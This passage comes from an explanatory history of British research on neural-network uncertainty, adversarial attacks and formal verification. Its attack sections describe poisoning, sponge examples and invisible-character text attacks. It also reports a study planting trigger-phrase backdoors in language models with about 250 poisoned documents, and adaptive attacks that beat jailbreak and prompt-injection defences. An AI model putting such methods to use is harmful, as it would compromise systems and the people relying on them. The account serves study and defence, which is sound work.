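Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales also worked in Cambridge's engineering department, but came to the problem from speech processing. Malinin had earlier worked on estimating uncertainty in the automatic assessment of spoken language, and Cambridge Assessment, the university's exam board, supported their research. They wanted to estimate uncertainty with a single pass through the network instead of many.

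Their prior network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of label probabilities instead of one set. The distribution is defined by one positive number for each label. Dividing each number by the total gives the predicted probabilities, and a larger total means the distribution is more concentrated around them. With three labels, (50, 50, 50) and (1, 1, 1) both predict a third each, but (50, 50, 50) indicates that the image is ambiguous and of a kind familiar from training. With (1, 1, 1), every set of probabilities is equally likely, so the network's uncertainty about the right probabilities is complete.

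Ordinary training does not teach a network to distinguish these cases, so Malinin and Gales trained theirs on familiar and unfamiliar images at once. They trained it to output a sharp distribution at the right label for familiar images and the flat (1, 1, 1) distribution for unfamiliar ones.

They tested whether it could use uncertainty to pick out images from other datasets mixed in with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen image from another dataset gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%.

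| Foreign images | Plain network | MC dropout | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.2 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 94.4 |
| Other objects (TinyImageNet) | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.3 |

All these figures use entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Dropout hardly improved on the plain network, and mutual information from dropout did worse on the house numbers, scoring 83.7. The Dirichlet's advantage appeared when Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to handwritten digits, which made familiar images ambiguous too. The score for entropy then fell to 58.4 for both the plain network and dropout, not far above guessing, while a measure of the Dirichlet's flatness still scored 99.8.

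A weakness of this method is that someone has to supply the unfamiliar examples. A designer who thinks to include snow has already dealt with much of the problem, and the method's success depends on other unfamiliar inputs resembling the ones in training. The method also slightly reduced accuracy, raising the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 8.0% to 8.5%. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) acknowledges that such networks typically predict less well than an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose answers are averaged. It proposes training a single network to imitate the full spread of an ensemble's answers, which keeps much of the benefit without having to run several networks.

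### Objections to dropout

Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, objected in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that dropout does not measure epistemic uncertainty at all. A proper posterior narrows as evidence accumulates, but the spread that dropout produces need not. If a training set gains a thousand new observations that happen to repeat it exactly, a Bayesian should become more certain. But the average training error under dropout does not change, so with the same dropout rate and weight penalty, training settles on the same weights and predictions vary as much from pass to pass as before.

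Kendall and Gal's depth figures partly answer Osband's complaint, since their epistemic variance fell with more data at a fixed dropout rate of 0.2. But it fell because the weights changed, and the theory does not guarantee that they will change by the right amount. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall acknowledged that calibrated uncertainty required a search over dropout rates, which is prohibitive for large models because the network must be retrained for each rate. Their more direct remedy replaces the on-or-off deletion with a smooth approximation, so that training can adjust the rate along with the weights and lower it as data accumulate. This addresses much of Osband's complaint, but it also weakens the original appeal of using dropout, which was that any existing dropout network already contained usable uncertainty.

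Foong, Burt and colleagues, also at Cambridge, made a more exact criticism in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). They proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, the simple families of distributions used in variational inference sometimes contain no good approximation to the posterior.

If a network using dropout is confident at two points, it must also be confident everywhere on the line between them, whether or not there was any training data there. The proof assumes that dropout isn't applied to the inputs. The variance of the prediction is then a constant plus one term for each hidden unit, and each term is a positive number times the square of that unit's output. The output is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other, so its square never curves downwards. The sum of these terms never does either, so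 the variance between two points can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points. Foong and colleagues proved a similar but weaker limit for the other popular family, which treats each weight as an independent Gaussian variable.

They then used two trusted reference methods to check that exact inference would have behaved better. When the data lay in two separate clusters, both methods were markedly less certain in the gap than near the data, whereas dropout was equally confident in both places. Neither a better optimiser nor a different prior could fix this, because the family of approximations available to dropout did not contain the right answer.

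The proof doesn't apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues showed that with two hidden layers, both families can match any continuous pattern of means and variances as closely as one likes. In *Liberty or Depth* (2020), Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Smith and Gal used this kind of flexibility to defend simple approximations, arguing that a deep network with a simple posterior can do what a shallow network needs a complicated one to do. But training may not find a good approximation even when one exists, and Foong and colleagues saw similar overconfidence in the deeper networks they trained. Their experiments used small, low-dimensional datasets, where a gap between clusters is easy to define and the true posterior is easier to estimate. It is less clear how much the problem matters for photographs.

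The test most relevant to practice was a large comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). It measured the accuracy and calibration of Bayesian and other methods on classification tasks as the data moved away from the training set. Deep ensembles, which DeepMind researchers had proposed in 2017, did best on most measures and held up better than dropout as the data shifted. An engineer makes a deep ensemble by training the same network several times from different random starting weights and averaging the outputs. About five networks were often enough.

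The success of ensembles was awkward for the Bayesian programme because they had not been derived from a posterior. The usual reply is that they approximate one. Each network is a plausible explanation of the data, and several distinct explanations may represent the posterior better than many small variations on one. This seems reasonable, but the theory came after the comparison had shown that ensembles worked well.

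### Driving somewhere new

Self-driving cars were the group's favourite application. Kendall and Gal open with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues argued that the part of the system that processes images must pass on its uncertainty as well as estimate it.

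Their example is a car approaching a junction as an oncoming vehicle prepares to turn across its path. The perception software detects the vehicle but misses its flashing indicator. If it passes on only its best guess, the next component predicts that the vehicle will go straight on. Suppose, for illustration, that perception gives a 40% chance that the indicator is on, and that vehicles turn 90% of the time with the indicator on and 5% with it off. The predicted chance of a turn is 5% if perception passes on only its best guess ("off"), but 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 39%, if it passes on the probabilities, which is high enough to justify braking.

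This was a position paper, and the junction is a hypothetical example. Its seven authors, all in Cambridge's engineering department, recommended Bayesian deep learning for every component. They had reservations about ensembles, arguing that one can't necessarily combine the resulting uncertainties meaningfully.

Three years later, Gal, then at Oxford, and Rowan McAllister, then at Berkeley, co-wrote a paper on autonomous driving with Filos, Tigas and colleagues, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). Their method used an ensemble, which they described as a simple approximation to the posterior. They also tried MC dropout.

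Their system, robust imitative planning, learns from recordings of expert driving. Each network in the ensemble estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a given path in the current scene. On familiar roads the networks agree. When they disagree about a path, the variance of their estimates serves as a warning. The planner then has to choose a path anyway, and the more cautious version judges each path by the network that likes it least:

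chosen path = the path y with the highest value of minₖ log qₖ(y | scene)

Here qₖ is the estimate from network k, and the full version also accounts for where the car is meant to go. If one network rates a swerve as excellent and another rates it as something no expert would do, the planner rejects the swerve and chooses a plan that every network rates as tolerable. A second version averages the networks' estimates.

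To test this, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a driving-simulator benchmark. They trained every system in one simulated town and tested it on road layouts that town did not have. The figures are the percentage of trips completed without an accident or traffic violation.

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network of the same kind | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Ensemble, average | 84 | 98 | 38 |
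| Ensemble, worst case | 87 | 88 | 42 |

The single network had previously scored almost 100% on the simulator's standard test, so that test was a poor guide to performance on new roads. The gain is large on hills and at roundabouts, but on unusual turns the margins of error overlap, with standard errors of 11 to 14 points on 70 trips. In 50 scenes that ended in a crash, the ensemble's variance four seconds earlier also helped to predict the crash, while the single network's own estimate of likelihood did not.

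Even the best system failed at most roundabouts. Filos and colleagues therefore added a version that hands control to an expert when the variance passes a threshold, then learns from what the expert does. Success rose with the number of demonstrations, but they warn that this version needs many of them and is prone to forgetting what it learned before. The expert was the simulator's own autopilot, which, unlike a human driver, is never distracted or slow to take over.

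### From image labels to the meaning of answers

None of the work described so far studied a frontier model, and little of it was aimed at one. Malinin and Gales begin with the safety of AI systems, but their examples are vehicles, medicine, finance and law. The methods were also difficult to apply directly to the largest models. Google trained PaLM, its 540-billion-weight language model of 2022, without dropout, so there was none to switch back on to estimate uncertainty. Training one such model was already very expensive, and an ensemble of five would have cost five times as much. The idea that carried over was to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much its answers disagreed.

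With text, the difficulty is that two answers can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Lorenz Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar dealt with this in *Semantic Uncertainty*, which appeared in February 2023. They had submitted it to a conference the previous autumn, so the research belongs to the period even though the publication falls just outside it. Their measure, semantic entropy, works as follows:

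1. Sample several answers to the same question from the language model, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Compare the answers in pairs with a second language model that judges whether one statement implies another. If each implies the other, put them in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups instead of over the individual answers.

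Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened and gives ten equally probable answers, each worded differently. Ordinary entropy over the ten strings is log 10, or 2.30 nats, which suggests complete confusion. If eight of the answers mean 1912 and two mean 1915, the semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings, is 0.50 nats. If all ten mean 1912, it is zero.

Kuhn and his colleagues ran their experiments on OPT, a family of openly available models from Meta. The versions they used had up to 30 billion weights, which was large for a university group but much smaller than the leading models. Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published a fuller test, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in *Nature* in June 2024. They tried six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and school arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average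 AUROC of 0.79 at separating wrong answers from right ones across the 30 combinations of model and question set. Ordinary entropy scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70.

They also applied a version of the method to biographies written by GPT-4, then one of the most capable models in the world. Their program split each biography into factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether GPT-4 answered them consistently. They estimated the probability of each meaning from how often it came up, so that the method needed no access to the model's internal probabilities. The later work is therefore relevant to frontier models because it studied one, but it is harder to establish whether the method has been used in practice.

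Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that the model might give a different one if asked again. A model that learned a falsehood from its training text will repeat it, and the semantic entropy of its answers will be close to zero. An ensemble of image classifiers also fails to detect a mistake that all its members learned.

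Later tests suggest that models can also make confident errors that don't come from falsehoods in the training text. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Adi Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model could reliably answer correctly and made trivial changes to the prompt. Some changes led the model to give a wrong answer with high certainty, including as measured by semantic entropy. Resampling doesn't catch these errors because every sample uses the same altered prompt.

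The opposite failure occurs when a question has more than one good answer. A model asked to name a city on the Danube may say Vienna, Budapest or Belgrade, and its semantic entropy will be high even though all three answers are correct. Tim Tomov and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich studied this in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), using ambiguous questions for which they had estimated how often each answer should appear. Methods that worked well on unambiguous questions, including those based on the spread of a model's answers, performed close to chance on these. Like the entropy of a single softmax output, the spread does not separate noise from gaps in the model's knowledge. Comparing several separately trained models, as mutual information does to separate the two, did not solve the problem either.

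## Attacks on learned models and defences against them

Uncertainty estimates help with inputs that happen to be unfamiliar, but an attacker can deliberately search for inputs on which the network is both wrong and confident.

For a classifier f and an image x, an adversarial example is an altered image x + r that satisfies two conditions:

f(x + r) ≠ f(x) and ‖r‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖r‖ measures the size of the alteration, and ε is the largest size allowed. One common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 4, an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 4 on the scale from 0 to 255. The limit is meant to keep people from noticing the change. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes such norms as a good proxy for human perception of images, but notes that text has no equally simple measure.

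Tiny changes can have a large effect because an image contains so many numbers. For example, a unit might add up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by 1 and lowers every other value by 1, the total rises by 150. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.4.

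Adversarial robustness concerns the worst input within the limit, however unlikely it is to occur by chance, whereas robustness to natural shift concerns average performance on a new kind of data, such as images of snowy roads. A network that withstands every change of up to 4 in pixel values may still fail in snow, which changes them by far more.

Attacks also differ in timing and purpose. An attacker can alter the input to a trained model at test time or plant examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning. In both cases the attacker usually wants the model to give wrong answers, but some attackers target availability instead, trying to make a system slow or expensive to run.

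### Segmentation networks at Oxford

Most early studies attacked classifiers that give a whole image one label. A self-driving car needs semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested eight segmentation architectures on internet photographs and street scenes. They measured how much of its normal intersection over union (IoU) each one kept under attack. IoU is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover.

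The smallest attack changed pixel values by at most 0.25, a difference that usually disappears when the values are rounded to whole numbers. Every network still lost at least 9% of its normal score. By contrast, ordinary blurring, JPEG compression or colour changes lowered the score of the network tested on them by at most about 2%.

Arnab and his colleagues found that a network's design mattered more than its size, whereas earlier work on classifiers had suggested that small networks were the most vulnerable. A network of 1.5 megabytes was often about as robust as one with 341 times as many parameters. Networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers, were generally more robust than those without. The most accurate network on clean images was not the most robust.

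The most robust network, Deeplab v2, processes each image at three sizes and combines the results. The table shows why this helps, giving the percentage of normal IoU that versions of the network processing images at a single size kept under a strong attack (ε = 8).

| Network's image size | Attack made at 50% | Attack made at 75% | Attack made at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 92.0 | 96.9 |
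| 75% | 99.5 | 17.9 | 89.9 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 79.0 | 15.5 |

An attack made for one image size does little damage at another. This suggests defending the network by altering each image slightly before processing it, which takes little computation. Arnab and his colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale, all with random settings, and each made the network much more robust.

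Arnab and colleagues then gave the attacker knowledge of the defence. They appealed to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They designed the new attack to find a change that would work on average across the random settings. Compression and blurring helped only marginally against this attack, and the other two transformations did not help at all. Other researchers had recently proposed similar transformations as defences without testing them against an attacker who knew about them.

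### Poisoning at Imperial

Luis Muñoz-González, Emil Lupu and others at Imperial studied poisoning with researchers at the University of Cagliari, who had worked on it for years. The attacker faces one optimisation problem inside another:

choose poison P to maximise L(validation data, ŵ), where ŵ = the weights learned from the clean data plus P

Here L is the model's error. Every change to P changes the weights that training produces, so a simple search would have to retrain the model at every step. The standard shortcut avoided this search, but its running time grew with the cube of the number of weights. It also required training to reach an almost exact solution, which rarely happens with neural networks.

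*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that runs training for a limited number of steps, then retraces them in reverse to work out how the poisoned example influenced each one. The method doesn't need to store the whole history of the weights, so it can in principle handle large networks.

| Task and model | Poisoned share of training data | Effect |
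|---|---|---|
| Spam, two linear classifiers | 15% | Error rises to as much as 30% |
| Spam, network with 10 hidden units | 15% | Error rises to as much as 25% |
| Handwritten digits, linear classifier | Under 6% | Error almost doubles |
| Making 8s look like 3s, linear classifier | Under 4% | Error on 8s rises from about 20% to 50% |
| Three digits, deep network | Under 1% | No significant change |

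The attack failed in the last row, which is the most important for modern systems. Under the same conditions, it raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that an attacker can significantly compromise neural networks by poisoning a small part of the training data, but their evidence comes from a network with only ten hidden units, which they attacked with similar results on spam and malware. They acknowledge that they had not tested deep networks extensively. The training sets were also tiny, with 100 emails, 100 programs or 1,000 digits.

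Later evidence on language models is more worrying. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando, Gal and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This doesn't conflict with the Imperial results, because planting a backdoor is easier than raising a model's error on everything. But if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, a larger training set offers less protection than the Imperial percentages might suggest. The largest model tested was much smaller than a frontier model.

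### Sponge examples

Muñoz-González and his colleagues describe attacks that cause general errors as attacks on availability, because they make the system useless. The Cambridge security researchers used "availability" for attacks that increase the time and energy a model uses. Their sponge examples exploit the gap between the computation a model needs for a typical input and for the worst-case input of the same length.

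Language models need much more computation for some inputs than for others, partly because they represent common words with one token each and split unfamiliar ones into pieces. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a 16-letter word that takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one wrong letter. Long outputs also take more computation, because the model repeats much of its calculation for each new token. Image classifiers offer less room for this attack, since their inputs and outputs have a fixed size. An attacker can only reduce the number of zeros inside the network, which raises energy use on some specialised chips that save energy by skipping zeros.

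Sponge examples multiplied the energy use of three translation models by between 26 and 31, and of a fourth by about 4. For image classifiers, the increase was only 1–3%. On one language task, random strings raised energy use to 13.5 times the normal level, compared with 26.6 times for sponge examples, so someone could do considerable damage without any skill.

The Cambridge group considered three attackers. One knows the model's weights, another can only send queries and measure the time or energy they take, and the third can do neither and must reuse examples found on a different model. When the attacker had full access, sponge examples increased one translator's energy use about 41-fold on a GPU. Examples found on that translator increased the energy use of three others at most 2.8-fold.

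The researchers also attacked Microsoft's commercial Azure translator, using only its response times. Inputs of 50 characters raised the delay from about a millisecond to as much as six seconds, and some produced translations thousands of characters long. This 6,000-fold increase is largely due to the very short initial delay, and the researchers could not see how Azure stored or reused earlier results. Azure reported confidence above 0.9 in its translations of sponge examples, so checking for low confidence would have missed the attack.

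The proposed defence is to measure how much time or energy the model uses on normal inputs, set a limit, and return an error message when an input exceeds it. This protects a phone's battery, but a self-driving car can't just return an error at a crowded junction, so its designers have to plan for the slowest case and provide a fallback, such as slowing to a stop.

Other groups quickly took up the idea. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), Cinà, Demontis and colleagues carried out the attack during training, so that the finished model wastes energy on every input. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) calls the Cambridge paper seminal. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) applies the attack to spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses and run on specialised low-energy chips.

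### Text that looks unchanged

Before 2021, most attacks on language software used misspellings or odd paraphrases that a careful reader could spot. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) changed the text's encoding without changing its appearance. They used invisible characters, identical-looking letters from other alphabets, codes that reverse the order in which characters are displayed, and codes that delete a character from the display but not from the file. They limited the attacker to a set number of these changes, from zero to five.

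Researchers tested eight models, including commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, on five tasks and found all eight vulnerable to changes to their input text. One change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three made most of them useless. In one example, a reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the French translation gives 4321. In another, a detector's estimate of the probability that an insult was toxic fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. For the translation experiments, finding each example took about seven minutes of computing and required only the model's outputs.

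Boucher and colleagues' claim to the first imperceptible attacks on modern language models needs some qualification. *Fall of Giants* (2021) had described an attack with invisible characters two months earlier, and spammers were already using the trick in 2018. The Cambridge work covered more kinds of change to the text and more tasks. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used similar encodings to manipulate results in Google and Bing, in *Boosting Big Brother*.

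Without changing the neural network, a developer can strip out suspicious characters, or convert the text to an image and read it back with character recognition. Stripping characters can damage legitimate text, since documents that mix English with Arabic or Hebrew may need the ordering codes. Character recognition takes extra computing.

This is typical of what Anderson's group brought from security engineering. In the Cambridge papers, the group starts with what an attacker wants and has the resources to do, then looks for the weakest part of the system, which may be the text encoding, the chip or the pricing. A machine learning paper might instead treat the network as the target and examine how far an attacker can change its input. Limiting how many requests a customer can send, for example, does little against someone who makes each request thousands of times more expensive. The group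 didn't invent threat models for machine learning, though. The Imperial paper used a detailed one, adapted from earlier work, that classifies attackers by goal, knowledge and ability to change data.

### Was this research useful?

Adversarial robustness research has a poor record on defences. In late 2017, Arnab and his colleagues listed many published defences that later attacks had broken, and wrote that no defence worked against every attack. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, added that neither attacks nor defences give the clear evidence a regulator needs to certify a network. This is one reason British groups also pursued proofs.

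Another criticism is that the attackers were unrealistic. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers need to keep their changes too small to notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover the sign. Ian Goodfellow, whose work had helped to make small perturbations a popular subject, was a co-author. The criticism applies to much of the Oxford study, where the strongest attacks assume access to the network's weights. It applies much less to *Bad Characters*, where the attacker's aim is to hide the change from a human reader, and hardly at all to the attack on Azure.

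Defenders of the field reply that it taught researchers to test a defence by assuming that the attacker knows about it and will adapt. That lesson carried over to chatbots. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including Shumailov, tested 12 recent defences for language models. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Others were designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model processes. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

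This result supports both sides. The method of evaluation was sound, and eight years after the Oxford study it was still exposing defences that looked strong only because nobody had attacked them properly. But researchers had still not developed a reliable defence. The methods for evaluating defences and describing attackers seem to have lasted better than the findings about particular networks. A jailbreak doesn't need to be imperceptible, so the norm limit that defined the image research has little relevance to it, but the attacker's knowledge and resources still matter.

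Little of this work was aimed at frontier models. Most of it concerned cars, spam filters, translators and other systems of the day. The Cambridge papers came closest because they attacked leading commercial language services, although these were specialised tools. The clearest evidence that any of the work was used is for sponge examples, which the Cambridge group and Microsoft added to a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, an American non-profit whose security catalogues many companies consult. The listing brought the attack to the attention of people who defend such systems, but it doesn't show that any developer of frontier models changed a product because of it.

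## Proving properties of neural networks

A network that resists every known attack may still fail against a stronger one, as many published defences did. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that no successful attack exists within stated limits. Researchers at Oxford and Imperial began applying it to neural networks in about 2016.

### Local robustness

The property they most often tried to prove is local robustness. Take an image x₀ that the network correctly labels c, and let ε be the largest permitted change to any pixel value. The network is locally robust at x₀ if, for every image x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε and every other label k:

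score of c at x > score of k at x

The property is local because it covers only images close to a given image, so a proof about one photograph of a cyclist doesn't cover another.

A verifier is a program that searches the region for the smallest gap between the score of c and the score of any other class. If the smallest gap is positive, the region contains no adversarial example. If it is negative, the image where it occurs is an adversarial example, which the verifier returns as a counterexample.

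A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Testing a million random images is not a sound way to prove robustness, because an untested image might fail. A method that calculates rough limits on the scores can be sound but incomplete, since it sometimes returns "unknown".

### Why proof is hard

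Most networks that people try to verify are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged otherwise, so ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Once every unit's state (on or off) is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and finding the maximum of a linear function over a box is easy. But each extra unit doubles the number of possible combinations of states, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

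In practice many units can't change state within the region. For example, if a unit's input stays between 3 and 5 for every permitted image, the unit is always on and needs no splitting. The difficulty therefore depends on how many units are unstable, meaning that they can change state, and this number usually grows with ε. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems in which a program rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

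Another set of problems, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, shows why a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist. He starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a formula so that every clause, such as "p or not q or r", is true. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

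Manino turns each formula into a network with one hidden layer. One way to do this is to represent true as 1 and false as 0, so that the unit ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 when the clause above fails and 0 when it holds. Further units reject any input that is not 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly settle every property of every ReLU network could therefore also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem. Manino uses the networks to test verifiers. He knows in advance which formulas have solutions, so he can tell when a verifier gives a wrong answer.

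### A worked proof

Consider a toy network with two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and this output:

f = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y)

Call the two units A and B. Suppose an output above 2 would be dangerous, so the task is to prove that f never exceeds 2.

Interval arithmetic, the quickest method, keeps only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. Both x + y and x − y lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2, and f is at most 4. This bound is sound but loose, because A outputs 2 only when y is 1 and B outputs 2 only when y is −1, so they cannot both output 2 at once. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same y.

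The triangle relaxation keeps that information. If a unit's input a lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then its output lies on or below the straight line that joins the ends of its graph:

ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l) / (u − l)

It also lies on or above both 0 and a, and these three lines enclose a triangle. Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is a/2 + 1. Adding the lines for both units gives:

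f ≤ (x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1 = x + 2 ≤ 3

The y terms cancel, which improves the bound from 4 to 3. It is still too high because the line is above each unit's actual output. At x = 1 and y = 0, for example, both units output 1, but the line gives 1.5 for each.

Splitting the problem according to whether each unit is on or off removes the remaining slack. If A is off, f is just the output of B, which the triangle limits to (x − y)/2 + 1, or at most 2. That settles this case without splitting on B. If A is on, the triangle for B still gives a bound of 3, so this case also needs a split on B.

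| Case | Value of f | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A off, B not split | At most (x − y)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| A on, B on | 2x | 2 |
| A on, B off | x + y | 2 |

Every input falls into one of these cases, so f never exceeds 2. It equals 2 at x = 1 and y = 0, so 2 is the true maximum. This procedure is called branch and bound. Splitting on both units from the start would have given the same answer with four cases. In a large network, branch and bound can save a lot of computation because one good bound may settle millions of cases at once.

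An alternative is to write the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input a and output z, one adds a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ a − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 1 forces z = a, and setting δ = 0 forces z = 0, so the constraints describe the unit exactly. General-purpose optimisation software can then search for the largest output. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints describe the triangle, so the software can use this relaxation to decide which cases to skip.

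### Searching layer by layer at Oxford

Huang and colleagues took a different route in 2016. Pixel values are whole numbers, so the region around an image contains a finite number of images, and a program could in principle check them all. There are far too many to check in practice, so their tool, DLV, searches inside the network as well:

1. Pick a layer, and within it the units whose values are furthest from the layer's average.
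2. Raise and lower those values in small steps, using Z3 (a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints) to check whether any combination changes the label.
3. If none does, move to the next layer, choose a region there that covers the previous one, and search it with finer steps.
4. If the label changes, work back to an image that would produce those values, and discard the result if no such image exists.

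They proved that this search finds an adversarial example if there is one, provided that the steps are minimal. Roughly, a step is minimal if checking its two ends is enough to detect any change of label between them. In a small demonstration of why this condition matters, their network had to classify points as above or below a curve. The nine grid points they checked around one input all received the same label, although the region also contained points with the other label. The tool found such a point only when it searched the first hidden layer.

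Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal steps is impractical, so their tool approximates them by refining the steps from layer to layer. They also assume that an image's features vary independently, which lets the tool search small groups of values separately. The guarantee holds only to the extent that these assumptions do.

The researchers ran all their experiments on a laptop. The tool usually took at most a few minutes to find an adversarial example for a digit network with 600,810 weights, and between seconds and 20 minutes for a network with 1.25 million weights that classified small colour photographs. They also applied it to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. The tool reported one street sign safe after varying up to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the network's second layer, which is only about 0.6% of them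 at most.

DLV's contribution was to treat a failed search for adversarial examples as evidence of safety, and to state the conditions under which that inference is valid. It was no better than existing tools at finding attacks. On 500 images of digits, it found adversarial examples for 98%, while an established attack found them for 99%, with smaller changes to the image on average.

### Encodings and faster tools at Imperial

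Alessio Lomuscio and Lalit Maganti used the mixed-integer encoding in *An Approach to Reachability Analysis for Feed-forward ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) to check whether a network could produce a given output from a given set of inputs. Local robustness is a special case of this problem. They used one very large constant for every unit instead of l and u. This gives the right answer but a loose relaxation, so later tools calculate separate limits for each unit.

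The encoding is sound and complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors in the software. It doesn't require pixel values to be whole numbers or features to be independent. However, the optimiser has to handle the entire network at once, and its running time can become very long.

In 2020, Elena Botoeva, Panagiotis Kouvaros, Lomuscio and others at Imperial published Venus, a tool that reduces the search by looking for units whose states depend on each other. In the toy network, the inputs to A and B add up to 2x, so if x is positive they can't both be negative. Once the verifier has turned A off, B must be on, so it can skip the case where both are off.

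Patrick Henriksen and Lomuscio published VeriNet in the same year. It calculates linear bounds layer by layer, which takes much less computation than solving a full mixed-integer program, and splits on the units that seem to affect the output most. These bounds are approximate, so they sometimes produce a counterexample that doesn't hold for the real network. VeriNet then starts an ordinary attack from that point, which often finds a real counterexample nearby. Henriksen and Lomuscio reported results on networks with more than 50,000 ReLUs.

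Progress was fast. Huang and colleagues mention an early method that worked with six neurons. They also mention Reluplex, a rival method from Stanford that dates from around the time of their own paper and that its developers had demonstrated on networks of 300 ReLUs. But the number of units is an imperfect measure of progress, since a large network with few unstable units can be easier to verify than a small one with many.

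### One account of many methods

Rudy Bunel, Philip Torr, Pawan Kumar and two colleagues, one of them at DeepMind, argued in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that many of the verifiers that existed by 2018 were forms of branch and bound, although they appeared to be based on different ideas. The verifiers differed in how they divided a problem, which part they examined next and how they calculated bounds.

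This let researchers improve each choice separately and combine the best ones. Bunel and his colleagues reported new combinations that ran about a hundred times faster than the previous best methods. They also assembled a shared set of test problems, because earlier papers had often used their own.

The Oxford paper probably had more lasting influence than any single British tool. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best verifiers in 2026 still combined branch and bound with fast linear bounds calculated on GPUs. The winning team, led from the University of Illinois, cites the Oxford paper for its branch and bound. The bounding methods that made the team's tool fast came mainly from American groups.

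### The international competition

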